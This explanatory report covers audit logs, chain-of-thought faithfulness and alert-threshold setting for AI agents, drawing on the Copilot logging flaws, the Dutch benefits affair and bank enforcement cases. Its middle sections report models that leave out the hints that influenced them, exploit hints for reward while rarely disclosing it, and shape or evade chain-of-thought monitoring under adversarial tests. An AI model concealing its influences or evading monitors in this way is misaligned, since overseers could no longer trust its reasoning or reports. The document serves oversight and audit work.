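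Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft on 4 July. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had already changed, although Microsoft's status page still listed the company as trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but issued no CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track known flaws. On 14 August, it told him that it did not plan to tell customers about the problem. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* also gives 17 August as the date of the fix, and lists the decision not to notify customers as reported rather than confirmed. Korman is the source for Microsoft's side of these exchanges.

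The fault was publicly known before his report. heise online's *AI assistant* notes that Michael Bargury, who co-founded an AI company, had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Microsoft had also promised in 2024 to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services, even if customers did not need to act. The promise did not cover this flaw because it was rated "important", one level below critical.

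Microsoft's reason for not issuing a number was that customers had nothing to install. This is reasonable for a flaw whose effects end with the fix, but the fix doesn't restore missing log entries. An organisation investigating events from before August 2025 needs to know that a missing entry doesn't prove that nobody opened a file. Without a notice, it would have to learn this from a blog post or the press.

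The fix seems to work. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an independent test in which the new audit records listed the files Copilot had reviewed, though this was a single test by one author.

### What the Copilot log contains now

Microsoft's documentation describes a detailed event record. Set against the six items, it covers some well and leaves others out.

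| Item | In the documented audit record | Not in the documented audit record |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Identifiers and names of files, emails and sites used; identifiers of messages | Text of the messages; contents of the files at the time |
| Versions | Model name, version and provider; agent version | Instructions given to the model |
| Score and threshold | Yes-or-no flags for suspected attacks | Any score or threshold |
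| Alternatives and overrides | Policy that blocked or restricted access to a file | Other options; a reviewer's decision |
| Authority | User who made the request | Person who approved the agent for this use |
| Time | Time of the interaction | |

This may be enough for an assistant that summarises documents, since the usual question is who read what. But the same type of log covers agents that customers build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. If the bank had built its lending agent there and relied on this log alone, the bank could show which files the agent opened before refusing the loan, but not the minimum score it applied.

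The text of the conversation is stored elsewhere. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft deliberately keeps prompts and answers out of the audit log for privacy and security. Authorised staff can view them in a separate Microsoft tool, and Office 365 IT Pros found Copilot's answers in compliance records stored in the user's mailbox. An investigator therefore has to match entries from different stores. Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent. A training page describes the "Messages" field as showing prompts and responses, but the technical definition lists only identifiers and flags.

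The same training page gives a default retention period of 180 days. Six months is at least 181 days, so the bank's log entry for the declined loan would have expired before the applicant and the regulator asked about it.

A documented field may also be empty. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* shows two sample records from December 2023. In one, the model details and the list of accessed files are blank, although another field identifies the open Word document. The other includes a model name but no version. Microsoft may fill these fields more reliably by now, but a customer would have to check its own records to find out.

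Sometimes a log omits an entire entry that the documentation says it records. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August and September 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log four kinds of administrative change, including changes to an agent's login requirements and to its conversation logging. Microsoft's documentation listed all four as logged. Microsoft fixed the problem by October, but in later tests Datadog found that two of the four were logged only intermittently or not at all. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they couldn't reproduce this. These entries would show who changed an agent's settings and when, so losing them removes evidence about both the agent's version and the authority for the change.

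### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch benefits office, Toeslagen, wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and demanded their childcare benefits back. It used a model that gave applications a risk score and selected high-scoring ones for an employee to review and handle. The model therefore affected who came under scrutiny but did not itself stop payments.

In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found the model's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Parliament then wanted to know whom the model had selected between 2014 and 2019. The government's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, from 2022, gave only a partial answer. The office had changed the model too often for a full comparison between periods. The analysis also could not state how much a single indicator had contributed to a score. A parent's score depended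 partly on the rest of the population, so no one could have explained her selection from her own file alone.

To reconstruct one selection, an investigator would need at least that month's version of the model, the parent's details as the model received them, and the data on everyone else. The analysis did show that people selected for review were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. These group patterns were enough to expose discrimination, but not to explain why the model had selected an individual parent.

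Two gaps in the records are clearer. First, the office had no adopted assessment of the model's privacy risks while the model was selecting those parents, and its managers adopted one only in March 2021. Second, the database did not include the letters in which the office asked parents for information. *Nieuwe data non respons*, a study of 130 parents who had received compensation, found database entries for 130 of these letters and 129 first reminders. The entries gave the date of each letter but not its text, so an investigator using only the database could establish that the office had written to a parent but not what it had asked her to send. Copies of the letters may still have existed elsewhere, since other departments kept their own records, many of which survived, and the study found a consistent administrative trail for these parents.

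Better records would probably have helped individual parents. A parent with a copy of the letter and a note of what the office found wrong with her reply would have had something specific to contest. An early risk assessment might also have led someone to question the use of nationality before the model went into service.

Better records are much less likely to have prevented the affair. The office knew that its model used nationality, because it had chosen the indicators. A later parliamentary inquiry concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and the law. Brandes argues that a good record of a wrong decision allows a reviewer to find the error, but this requires a reviewer who is willing to look.

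For twelve days in February 2016, the tax authority classed people as having acted with intent or gross negligence if they owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit for a year, or at least €5,000 in other benefits. It labelled 990 people this way without examining their cases, to keep its workload manageable. A complete and accurate record of the decision about a parent who owed childcare benefit would have needed only the amount she owed, the €3,000 threshold, the date and the instruction staff were following, and it would have shown that nobody had considered whether she had done anything wrong.

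## Why a system's explanation is not a record of its decision

When the applicant asks why the bank refused her loan, the bank may hold three accounts of the decision. The first is the harness's record of what the agent received and did during the run. The second is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it answers. The third is an explanation the bank produced afterwards, such as the refusal letter.

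The harness's record, the model's chain of thought and the letter to the applicant can disagree, even though staff may file all three under "reasons". Suppose the harness recorded a credit score of 612 and a payslip that belonged to another applicant. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that the applicant's debts were too high for her income, without mentioning the score. The reason given in the letter was that her score was below the minimum of 620. All three may be accurate as far as they go, since the score was too low and the debts did look high next to the wrong income. But the harness's record doesn't show which fact the model relied on, the chain of thought doesn't show that the payslip was someone else's, and the letter leaves out both the debts and the payslip.

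Asking the agent for its reasons six months later would add a poor fourth account. The model has no memory of its earlier computation, so it would write a plausible justification from whatever documents the bank gave it that day.

### Four premises

A chain of thought looks like better evidence than a letter, because the model wrote it while handling the case. To treat it as evidence of why the agent refused, an auditor has to accept four premises:

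1. The model wrote the text before it acted.
2. The act depended on the text.
3. The text contains whatever mattered to the decision.
4. The bank has the text as the model wrote it.

Timing is the easiest to check, because a model generates its text in order and the harness can record when the reasoning ended and when the refusal went out. However, the prompt may have settled the answer before the model wrote any reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls it post-hoc rationalisation when a model writes a plausible case for an answer that was already fixed.

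Researchers test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes early experiments in which models could still reach the correct answer. Answers probably depend more on the written reasoning when the problem is harder. A model working through a long proof may need to write out its intermediate steps, much as a person needs paper for long division. Comparing 612 with 620 requires no written steps, so the reasoning given for a simple loan refusal might not affect the decision.

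Some evidence from inside a model suggests that its verdict can depend on its written reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a model look for security flaws in code. They found a pattern in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) associated with writing that a flaw exists. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The difference is modest, and they don't claim that it validates the reasoning text as a whole.

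### The hint experiments

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models write down what influenced their answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions and added hints of six types, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which later repeated the test on other models, explains how the test works. The model answers each question once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If it switches to the hinted answer, the hint has probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention this.

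When a hint influenced its answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is complete. In another experiment, training led models to exploit hints more often to earn rewards, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

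Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his grading was more generous. Grading clearly matters, since two methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% on the same cases. An auditor therefore can't apply a published rate to the bank's agent.

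Models also mentioned some types of influential hint much more often than others. They mentioned 79.4% of those presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those in which the model was told it had chosen the same answer before. A lending agent that finds an earlier refusal in an applicant's file is in a similar position to a model given the second type of hint.

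Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested loan decisions. Their software made two versions of each of up to 2,500 invented applications, changing one detail between them, and had seven models approve or reject each version. When a model approved one version and rejected the other, the software checked whether the model had cited that detail as a reason.

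Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of responses, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points, and they also mostly did not cite the tone.

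An auditor reading only one half of such a pair would find a sensible argument about debt, and only the comparison reveals the influence of religion. But a language model wrote the variations and may have changed more than one detail. A difference of 3.7 points across thousands of applications also doesn't show whether religion affected any one applicant.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that models sometimes leave out important information even when they need to write out their reasoning to solve a problem, which makes these omissions matter more. The paper tested only harmless behaviours in fairly small models.

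### Summaries in place of the original

A bank that rents its model may never receive the chain of thought, because some providers release only a summary. Li and colleagues warn that summarising can remove hesitation and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the model wrote "this payslip may belong to someone else, but I'll continue", the summary could omit the most important sentence in the file. Even if the bank could prove that it had stored the summary unaltered, it would still not have what the model wrote.

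Davies and Bearman note two reasons for providers to withhold a model's original reasoning: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information absent from the final answer. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders such as accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the company. Even professional evaluators may currently lack this access. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, it compared the model with the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

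A system's original reasoning may also be hard to read. In one account of its agents' misbehaviour, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside extracts from the agents' reasoning. An auditor would need both, because an interpretation is another account written after the fact.

### How much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals

A monitor may be able to work out what a model did even from incomplete text, a property researchers call monitorability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

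In these tests, Astra performs a task and a second model, acting as the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did, for example whether a hint changed its answer. The monitor's score is the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR},$$

where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

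A monitor that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain-of-thought lengths. Much of the gap came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, including more that were empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when they were longer. In some tests, length didn't explain the gap. On certain health questions, a planted opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion.

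Astra also has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought. When told to follow a rule about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, it complied in 60.9% of medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a tester told it not to think about a history question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. A log of that run would contain a chain of thought unrelated to the answer. OpenAI's production monitor therefore also checks the model's actions.

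OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that these findings come largely from adversarial tests in which staff told the model to evade monitors. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and the system card gives this as the reason for releasing the model. The card adds that OpenAI won't accept a further decline beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

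The condition about adversarial tests applies only to evasion. The drop in monitorability also appeared in ordinary tests where nobody asked Astra to hide anything, and those are closer to the bank's situation. The condition about easy tasks gives the bank little reassurance either, since many routine refusals are easy. OpenAI says that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, but that it has no current plans to let customers switch the reasoning off.

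Google DeepMind has also said that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than past models, though it describes the model's reasoning as legible and informative. Davies and Bearman found that developers use different tests and mostly run them privately, so nobody can yet say which company's models are easiest to monitor.

### What incomplete text still reveals

Reasoning text can expose misconduct that an action log would miss. If a model does badly on a safety test, its actions look the same whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose. If its chain of thought mentioned failing on purpose, that would help distinguish the two. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that could see only actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in two small models of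 a different design.

The case for reading a model's reasoning is strongest for hard tasks, where a model that can't hide its working has to write some of it down. This is also a good reason to keep the reasoning along with the final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found that models mentioned hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned them in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers.

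Silence is much weaker evidence than a confession. Suppose an auditor starts with a probability $q$ that an improper factor influenced a decision, and that the model mentions such factors at rate $a$ when they do influence it and never otherwise. If the text doesn't mention the factor, the probability that it still played a part is

$$P(\text{influenced} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{q(1-a)}{q(1-a) + (1-q)}.$$

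If $q = 50\%$, silence lowers the probability only to 43% at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 25%, but to 9% at 89.9%, the best rate in Young's study. The formula slightly overstates how informative the text is, because models also mention factors that they don't use. In the loan tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics and then dismissed them as irrelevant.

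Language models can also misjudge a system's written reasoning. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three language models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and even the reference answer, and asked whether each security analysis was right. For the model in their main test, the panel's three-way verdict matched human reviewers 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. A bank that used language models to review thousands of chains of thought would need to check a sample by hand.

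### Reasons calculated for a score

Credit scores often come from statistical models that write no reasoning at all. To explain one, analysts can calculate a feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs. For a simple weighted sum, the contribution of input $i$ is

$$c_i = w_i(x_i - b_i),$$

where $w_i$ is its weight, $x_i$ the applicant's value and $b_i$ a baseline chosen for comparison.

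The main reason given for a decision can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a bank's credit score starts at 400 and adds 4 points for each $1,000 of income and 20 for each year at the current address. An applicant with an income of $38,000 and three years at her address scores 612. Compared with the average applicant, who has $48,000 and four years, she loses 40 points for income and 20 for time at her address. Compared with the average approved applicant, who has $50,000 and seven years, she loses 48 for income and 80 for time at her address. The bank could truthfully give either her income or her time at her address as the main reason for her low score, depending on which comparison it used.

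With more complex models, someone must also choose how to divide an effect that two inputs produce together. An attribution can't show whether an input belonged to someone else or what the lending agent did with the score. If the bank runs the calculation months later on an updated model, the result will explain a score the applicant never received.

### What an auditor may infer

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who draws a conclusion from reasoning text should list every link the conclusion depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. For the lending agent, much of the support would have to come from the other records.

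| In the stored chain of thought | What an auditor may infer | What could corroborate it |
|---|---|---|
| The model quotes a figure from someone else's payslip | The payslip probably reached the model | The harness's copy of the input |
| The model writes that it will skip the income check | There are strong grounds to investigate | The log of calls to the second agent |
| The model writes that it has verified her income | It made the claim | The second agent's reply |
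| The model gives her debts as the reason | Her debts may have mattered | Repeated runs that change only the debts |
| The model doesn't mention her religion | Very little | Paired tests across many applications |

The bank could therefore tell the regulator that the agent received the wrong payslip and that the model wrote about the applicant's debts. It would have to label the claim that her debts caused the refusal as an assumption, even if repeated runs made it more plausible.

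## How alert thresholds are set and moved

Even if monitoring covers every action an AI system takes, people can look closely at only a few of them, so most monitors give each action a score. Actions that score above the alert threshold go to a reviewer. The rest usually go unreviewed, so the choice of threshold also determines how much harm the organisation will miss.

### From activity to a score

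The simplest score is a quantity, such as the total money an agent has moved in five days, and a rule might raise an alert if that total passes $10,000. A statistical monitor measures how far an action departs from a usual pattern, such as a customer's normal spending. An organisation can also have a language model read an agent's run and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the run is to contain a violation.

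A rating of 90 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of harm. To estimate the actual chance, staff have to review a batch of runs rated around 90 and count the harmful ones, then repeat this whenever the monitor changes. If a provider updates the model that does the rating, runs that used to score 90 may now score 80 and no longer trigger an alert at a threshold of 85, even though nobody has changed the threshold.

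The true positive rate (TPR) is again the share of real cases that a monitor catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, or at best leaves one unchanged. The chance that an alert is real also depends on the base rate $b$, which is the share of all activity that is in fact harmful:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{\text{TPR} \times b}{\text{TPR} \times b + \text{FPR} \times (1-b)}.$$

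### A million actions a day

Suppose a bank's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. At a low threshold, the monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That gives 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones a day, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real. False alerts outnumber true ones even at a false positive rate of 1% because there are about 10,000 harmless actions for every harmful one.

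The bank could raise the threshold until the monitor catches 60% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.04% of harmless ones.

| Per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 95 | 60 |
| Harmful actions missed | 5 | 40 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | About 400 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 13% |
| Reviewers needed, at ten minutes an alert | About 210 | About 10 |

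If the bank has only ten reviewers, the higher threshold is clearly better. At the lower one, they could review about 480 of the 10,094 alerts in an eight-hour day. If they picked those alerts at random, they would find four or five harmful actions instead of 60. They could start with the highest scores, but that would amount to using the higher threshold.

So it is reasonable for the bank to take staffing into account, but it should know how many harmful actions it will miss. Forty missed actions a day is 14,600 a year. The lower threshold would catch 35 more a day but require 9,634 more reviews, or about 46 hours of work for each extra harmful action caught. That is a lot of time to find a misfiled letter, but very little to stop a large fraudulent transfer. A bank whose agents do both kinds of work would need a different threshold for each.

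A better monitor reduces the tradeoff between missing harmful actions and adding review work. Suppose the bank keeps the lower threshold but runs a slower, more thorough automatic check on every alert. If this second check keeps 90% of the true alerts and removes 95% of the false ones, reviewers will receive about 86 true alerts and 500 false ones. The bank will catch 26 more harmful actions than at the higher threshold and need about 12 reviewers a day instead of ten. The gain depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both wrongly flag the same kind of harmless payment, the second will remove few false alerts.

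### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many alerts, most of them false. A reviewer who handles 48 alerts a day would see a real one about every two days at the lower threshold, and about six real ones a day at the higher threshold. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every real case.

If reviewers are fatigued enough, a lower threshold can catch less harm than a higher one. Suppose they recognise all 60 real cases flagged at the higher threshold. The lower threshold flags 95 real cases, so they must recognise more than about 63% of them to do better. If they recognised half, the bank would pay 210 people to catch 47 or 48 harmful actions instead of 60.

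There is little evidence on how far reviewers' attention falls. Srikumar and Nguyen report that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical signals, and that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. But burnout can have other causes, such as night shifts, and it doesn't measure how many real alerts analysts miss. Their article argues for better monitoring and is not a study of reviewers, so it makes fatigue a plausible concern but gives no number that a bank could use in place of the 63%. The bank could measure its own rate by slipping known harmful cases into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

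Reviewing an AI agent's decisions may also take longer than ten minutes. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a reviewer may have to judge whether an agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of the field as well as speed.

### U.S. Bank's fixed number of alerts

The best-documented cases of badly set thresholds come from monitoring bank payments. US law requires banks to look for signs of money laundering and to file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The systems in these cases used fixed rules or statistical scores, not language models or AI agents. But people decided where to set the thresholds, and a company monitoring AI agents would face the same decisions.

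U.S. Bank's software scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted in a 2018 settlement, the bank had set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, as the vendor had recommended. The bank could instead have set a score threshold based on risk and reviewed every transaction that scored above it.

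Fixing the number of alerts a day hides changes in risk. If harmful actions in the earlier example rose from 100 to 1,000 a day, a monitor limited to 460 alerts would still send 460. A monitor that uses a threshold would send about 1,000 instead of 460, and the increase would prompt someone to ask why.

U.S. Bank cut its monthly quota from 1,500 alerts in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. It usually said it wanted investigators to spend their time on a second set of alerts, which came from fixed rules and were more likely to reveal suspicious activity. This would have been sensible if the bank had worked through those alerts, but it also capped the six rules that produced the most. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers (possibly with some duplicates) triggered alerts for wire transfers, and the bank investigated fewer than 100 of them.

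The bank set the caps according to its staffing. It had about 30 investigators in 2012, when it held more than $340 billion in assets. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) quotes an employee's note that the number of alerts worked was "based solely on staffing levels". It also describes another limit, under which an account that had triggered an alert could not trigger a new one for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became. A limited review of three rules in 2013 found that the 90-day limit had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

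The bank knew from its own tests that it was missing suspicious activity. From 2007, investigators reviewed samples of activity that fell just below the alert limits. By October 2009, they had examined 47 items in that year's tests and filed suspicious activity reports on 17. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer gave this rate as 26% in a memo, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. In November 2011, an employee reported that average rates over the past year had ranged from 30% to 80% across the four rules tested. A report shows that an investigator judged the activity to meet the legal test for suspicion, not that a crime took place. Even so, these rates meant the limits were much too high.

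In April 2012, the bank stopped the tests. According to the minutes, most of the suspicious customers the tests found would later cross the threshold anyway. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed the threshold, and did not account for how long the others had gone without review. The Department of Justice calls this explanation a pretext. The bank stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to investigate.

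The bank's new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the quota on statistical alerts. In February 2013, staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The number of alerts then ranged from 380 to 610, and investigators saw about as many as before.

The bank later re-examined six months of transactions from before it fixed these and other monitoring faults. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 late reports, covering more than $318 million, to the suppression of alerts alone. The review yielded about one report for every 11 alerts, a much lower rate than in the earlier tests. Those tests covered only a few rules and activity just below the limits. Their rates supported lowering the limits but did not reliably show how much suspicious activity lay further below them.

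### What TD Bank left out

Changing an alert threshold cannot produce alerts on transactions that a system never scores, and much of the activity at TD Bank's US business was never scored. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* on TD, which the bank admitted when it agreed to plead guilty in 2024, says that the bank's automated system excluded domestic automated clearing house payments (such as wages and regular bills), most checks and several other types of transaction. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank failed to monitor 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value. The unmonitored transactions totaled $18.3 trillion and included both lower-risk and higher-risk payments.

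Some payments went through the system but could hardly ever trigger an alert. In 2020, TD added Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two rules written for wire transfers. The rules flagged personal accounts with more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days. But personal customers could send only $10,000 through Zelle in any 30 days. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the bank expected these rules to produce fewer than ten alerts a month, yet it cited them to a regulator as examples of its Zelle monitoring. (TD neither admitted nor denied the findings in that order that go beyond its plea agreements.)

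TD also made it much easier to change a rule if the change produced fewer alerts. For transactions involving high-risk countries, executives approved only threshold changes that would not increase the number of false positives. FinCEN says that adding every country on the bank's own high-risk list to its cash-machine rules would have increased the alerts from those rules by more than 250%. In about 2011, the bank switched off several rules on large cash activity by businesses to recalibrate them, and didn't switch them back on until late 2022. Two money-laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions that those rules might have flagged.

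Much of this happened because TD's executives expected each department's spending to stay flat from year to year, even as revenue grew. But the bank's thresholds also wasted staff time. A consultant found in 2019 that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that investigators struggled to focus on high-risk customers. TD applied the same dollar thresholds to a Fortune 500 company as to a business with one owner, although a sum that is routine for the large company might be alarming for the small one. According to FinCEN, TD had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018. The following year, when a senior executive raised concerns about resources, TD's global head of anti-money-laundering responded in part by looking for ways to make reviews less rigorous.

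In 2018, a senior TD compliance executive told an oversight committee about another US bank's settlement that February, which partly concerned that bank's decision to stop testing its thresholds. The Department of Justice doesn't name the other bank, but the description fits U.S. Bank. The executive assured the committee that TD tested below the threshold of every rule. In fact, TD had effectively stopped, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of about 40 rules.

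These two enforcement cases show how long such practices can last, though not how common they are. U.S. Bank's caps came to light only after a new examiner from its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), began asking about them in 2014. The examiner had once worked at the bank. A company that monitors its own AI agents may have no outside examiner to ask such questions.

### When a crash counts as an incident

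Another kind of threshold determines which events an organisation must report. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets one for cars with driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises, and for cars with automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a serious crash within five days of learning about it if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A crash counts as serious if, for example, someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian. "Engaged" includes failed or abandoned attempts to switch the system on.

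The window begins before impact because a system may hand back control just before the car hits something. In 2022, NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system had struck emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before impact. A rule that counted only crashes in which the system was engaged at impact could have left out many of these.

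That finding can't have been the original reason for the window. Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021) shows that the 30 seconds were already in the first version of the order, a year earlier. The closest thing to an official reason is in NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which says the order covers crashes while a system is engaged "or immediately after it is in use". This explains why the window extends before impact, but not why it lasts 30 seconds.

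A longer window also brings in irrelevant crashes. A driver might switch off the system on leaving a motorway and hit a parked car 20 seconds later through no fault of the software. But NHTSA asks companies to state whether the system was engaged, so it can set such a case aside after reading the report. Finding a relevant crash that nobody had to report would be much harder.

NHTSA moved several of these thresholds in 2025. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five because the old deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while its own follow-up often took several days to begin. Unlike U.S. Bank's minutes, this explanation gives outsiders something to check. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious result was that a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation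 Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the decision to scale back the requirements. Anyone comparing crash counts from before and after June 2025 has to allow for these changes, since reports could fall even if the cars became no safer.

The reporting deadline starts when the company learns of the crash, so even a well-written rule depends on the company finding out. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites an official investigation that found Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks later, from social media, and of another after a month. Ford was collecting data from its cars but had not designed the programme to send crash data. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies that can detect crashes remotely to do so.

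A bank could make the same mistake when defining incidents for its lending agent. Suppose the agent misreads an income, recommends a refusal, and passes the case to an employee, who clicks "confirm" ten seconds later. If the bank counts only errors in decisions the agent made alone, it will miss this one. It would count the error if its definition included every case the agent had worked on before the decision.

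### Safeguards

The Department of Justice says US banks should test their thresholds, document why those thresholds suit the bank's risks, have the system independently validated, and assign enough staff. The two cases show how each of these measures can fail. The same measures would suit a company monitoring AI agents.

The most informative test is to review a sample of what the monitor did not flag. In the million-action example, 9,634 actions a day fall between the two thresholds, and 35 of them are harmful. If the bank uses the higher threshold and reviews 300 actions a day from this band, it will find about one harmful action a day. If it instead draws 300 a day at random from everything below the higher threshold, it will find about one every 83 days.

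Sampling only near the threshold leaves the bank ignorant of what lies further down, including activity by people who deliberately stay well below it. A random sample covers this too, but it has to be large. If reviewers find nothing harmful in $n$ randomly chosen actions, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If reviewers check 10,000 actions that scored below the alert threshold and find no harm, harmful actions could still make up 3 in 10,000 of all actions below it. At a million such actions a day, the monitor would miss about 300 harmful ones daily. A clean sample is therefore weak reassurance when harm is rare, but finding even a few harmful actions is strong evidence that the threshold is too high.

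The bank also needs to decide in advance what result would make it lower the threshold. U.S. Bank tested for about five years, and members of the committee that set its thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank lacked the investigators to handle the extra alerts. If it had committed to lowering the thresholds whenever, say, 20% of sampled items led to a report, its managers would have had to hire more investigators or openly break their own rule.

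Every threshold change needs a recorded reason and the evidence for it. TD later told a regulator that it had left out domestic clearing house payments because they were low risk, but FinCEN says the bank could find no documents supporting this. U.S. Bank recorded a false reason for ending its tests. If the minutes had included the data, a reader could have seen that most customers in the sample had not crossed the threshold. A useful record would give the old and new values, the expected change in alerts and missed cases, the test results, and who requested and approved the change.

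The person who approves a higher threshold should not be someone who saves money from it. At U.S. Bank, the same chief compliance officer oversaw the monitoring and received the requests for more investigators. He also removed references to the caps from a presentation to the chief executive. According to FinCEN, the responsible officer at TD let a subordinate approve rule changes and generally didn't review the decisions. Separate approval takes time, which could be dangerous during an attack, so a company could let its duty team lower a threshold immediately and require a second signature only to raise one.

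Independent validation costs money too, and U.S. Bank avoided it for years, although the OCC had recommended it since 2008. As late as 2013, the employee who ran the system was writing the validation himself and asking a colleague to sign it, while assuring the colleague that signing did not involve actually validating anything. Validating a monitor for AI agents is harder because there are fewer accepted methods for doing so. Rao and colleagues describe validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as nascent and list the balance between automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question.

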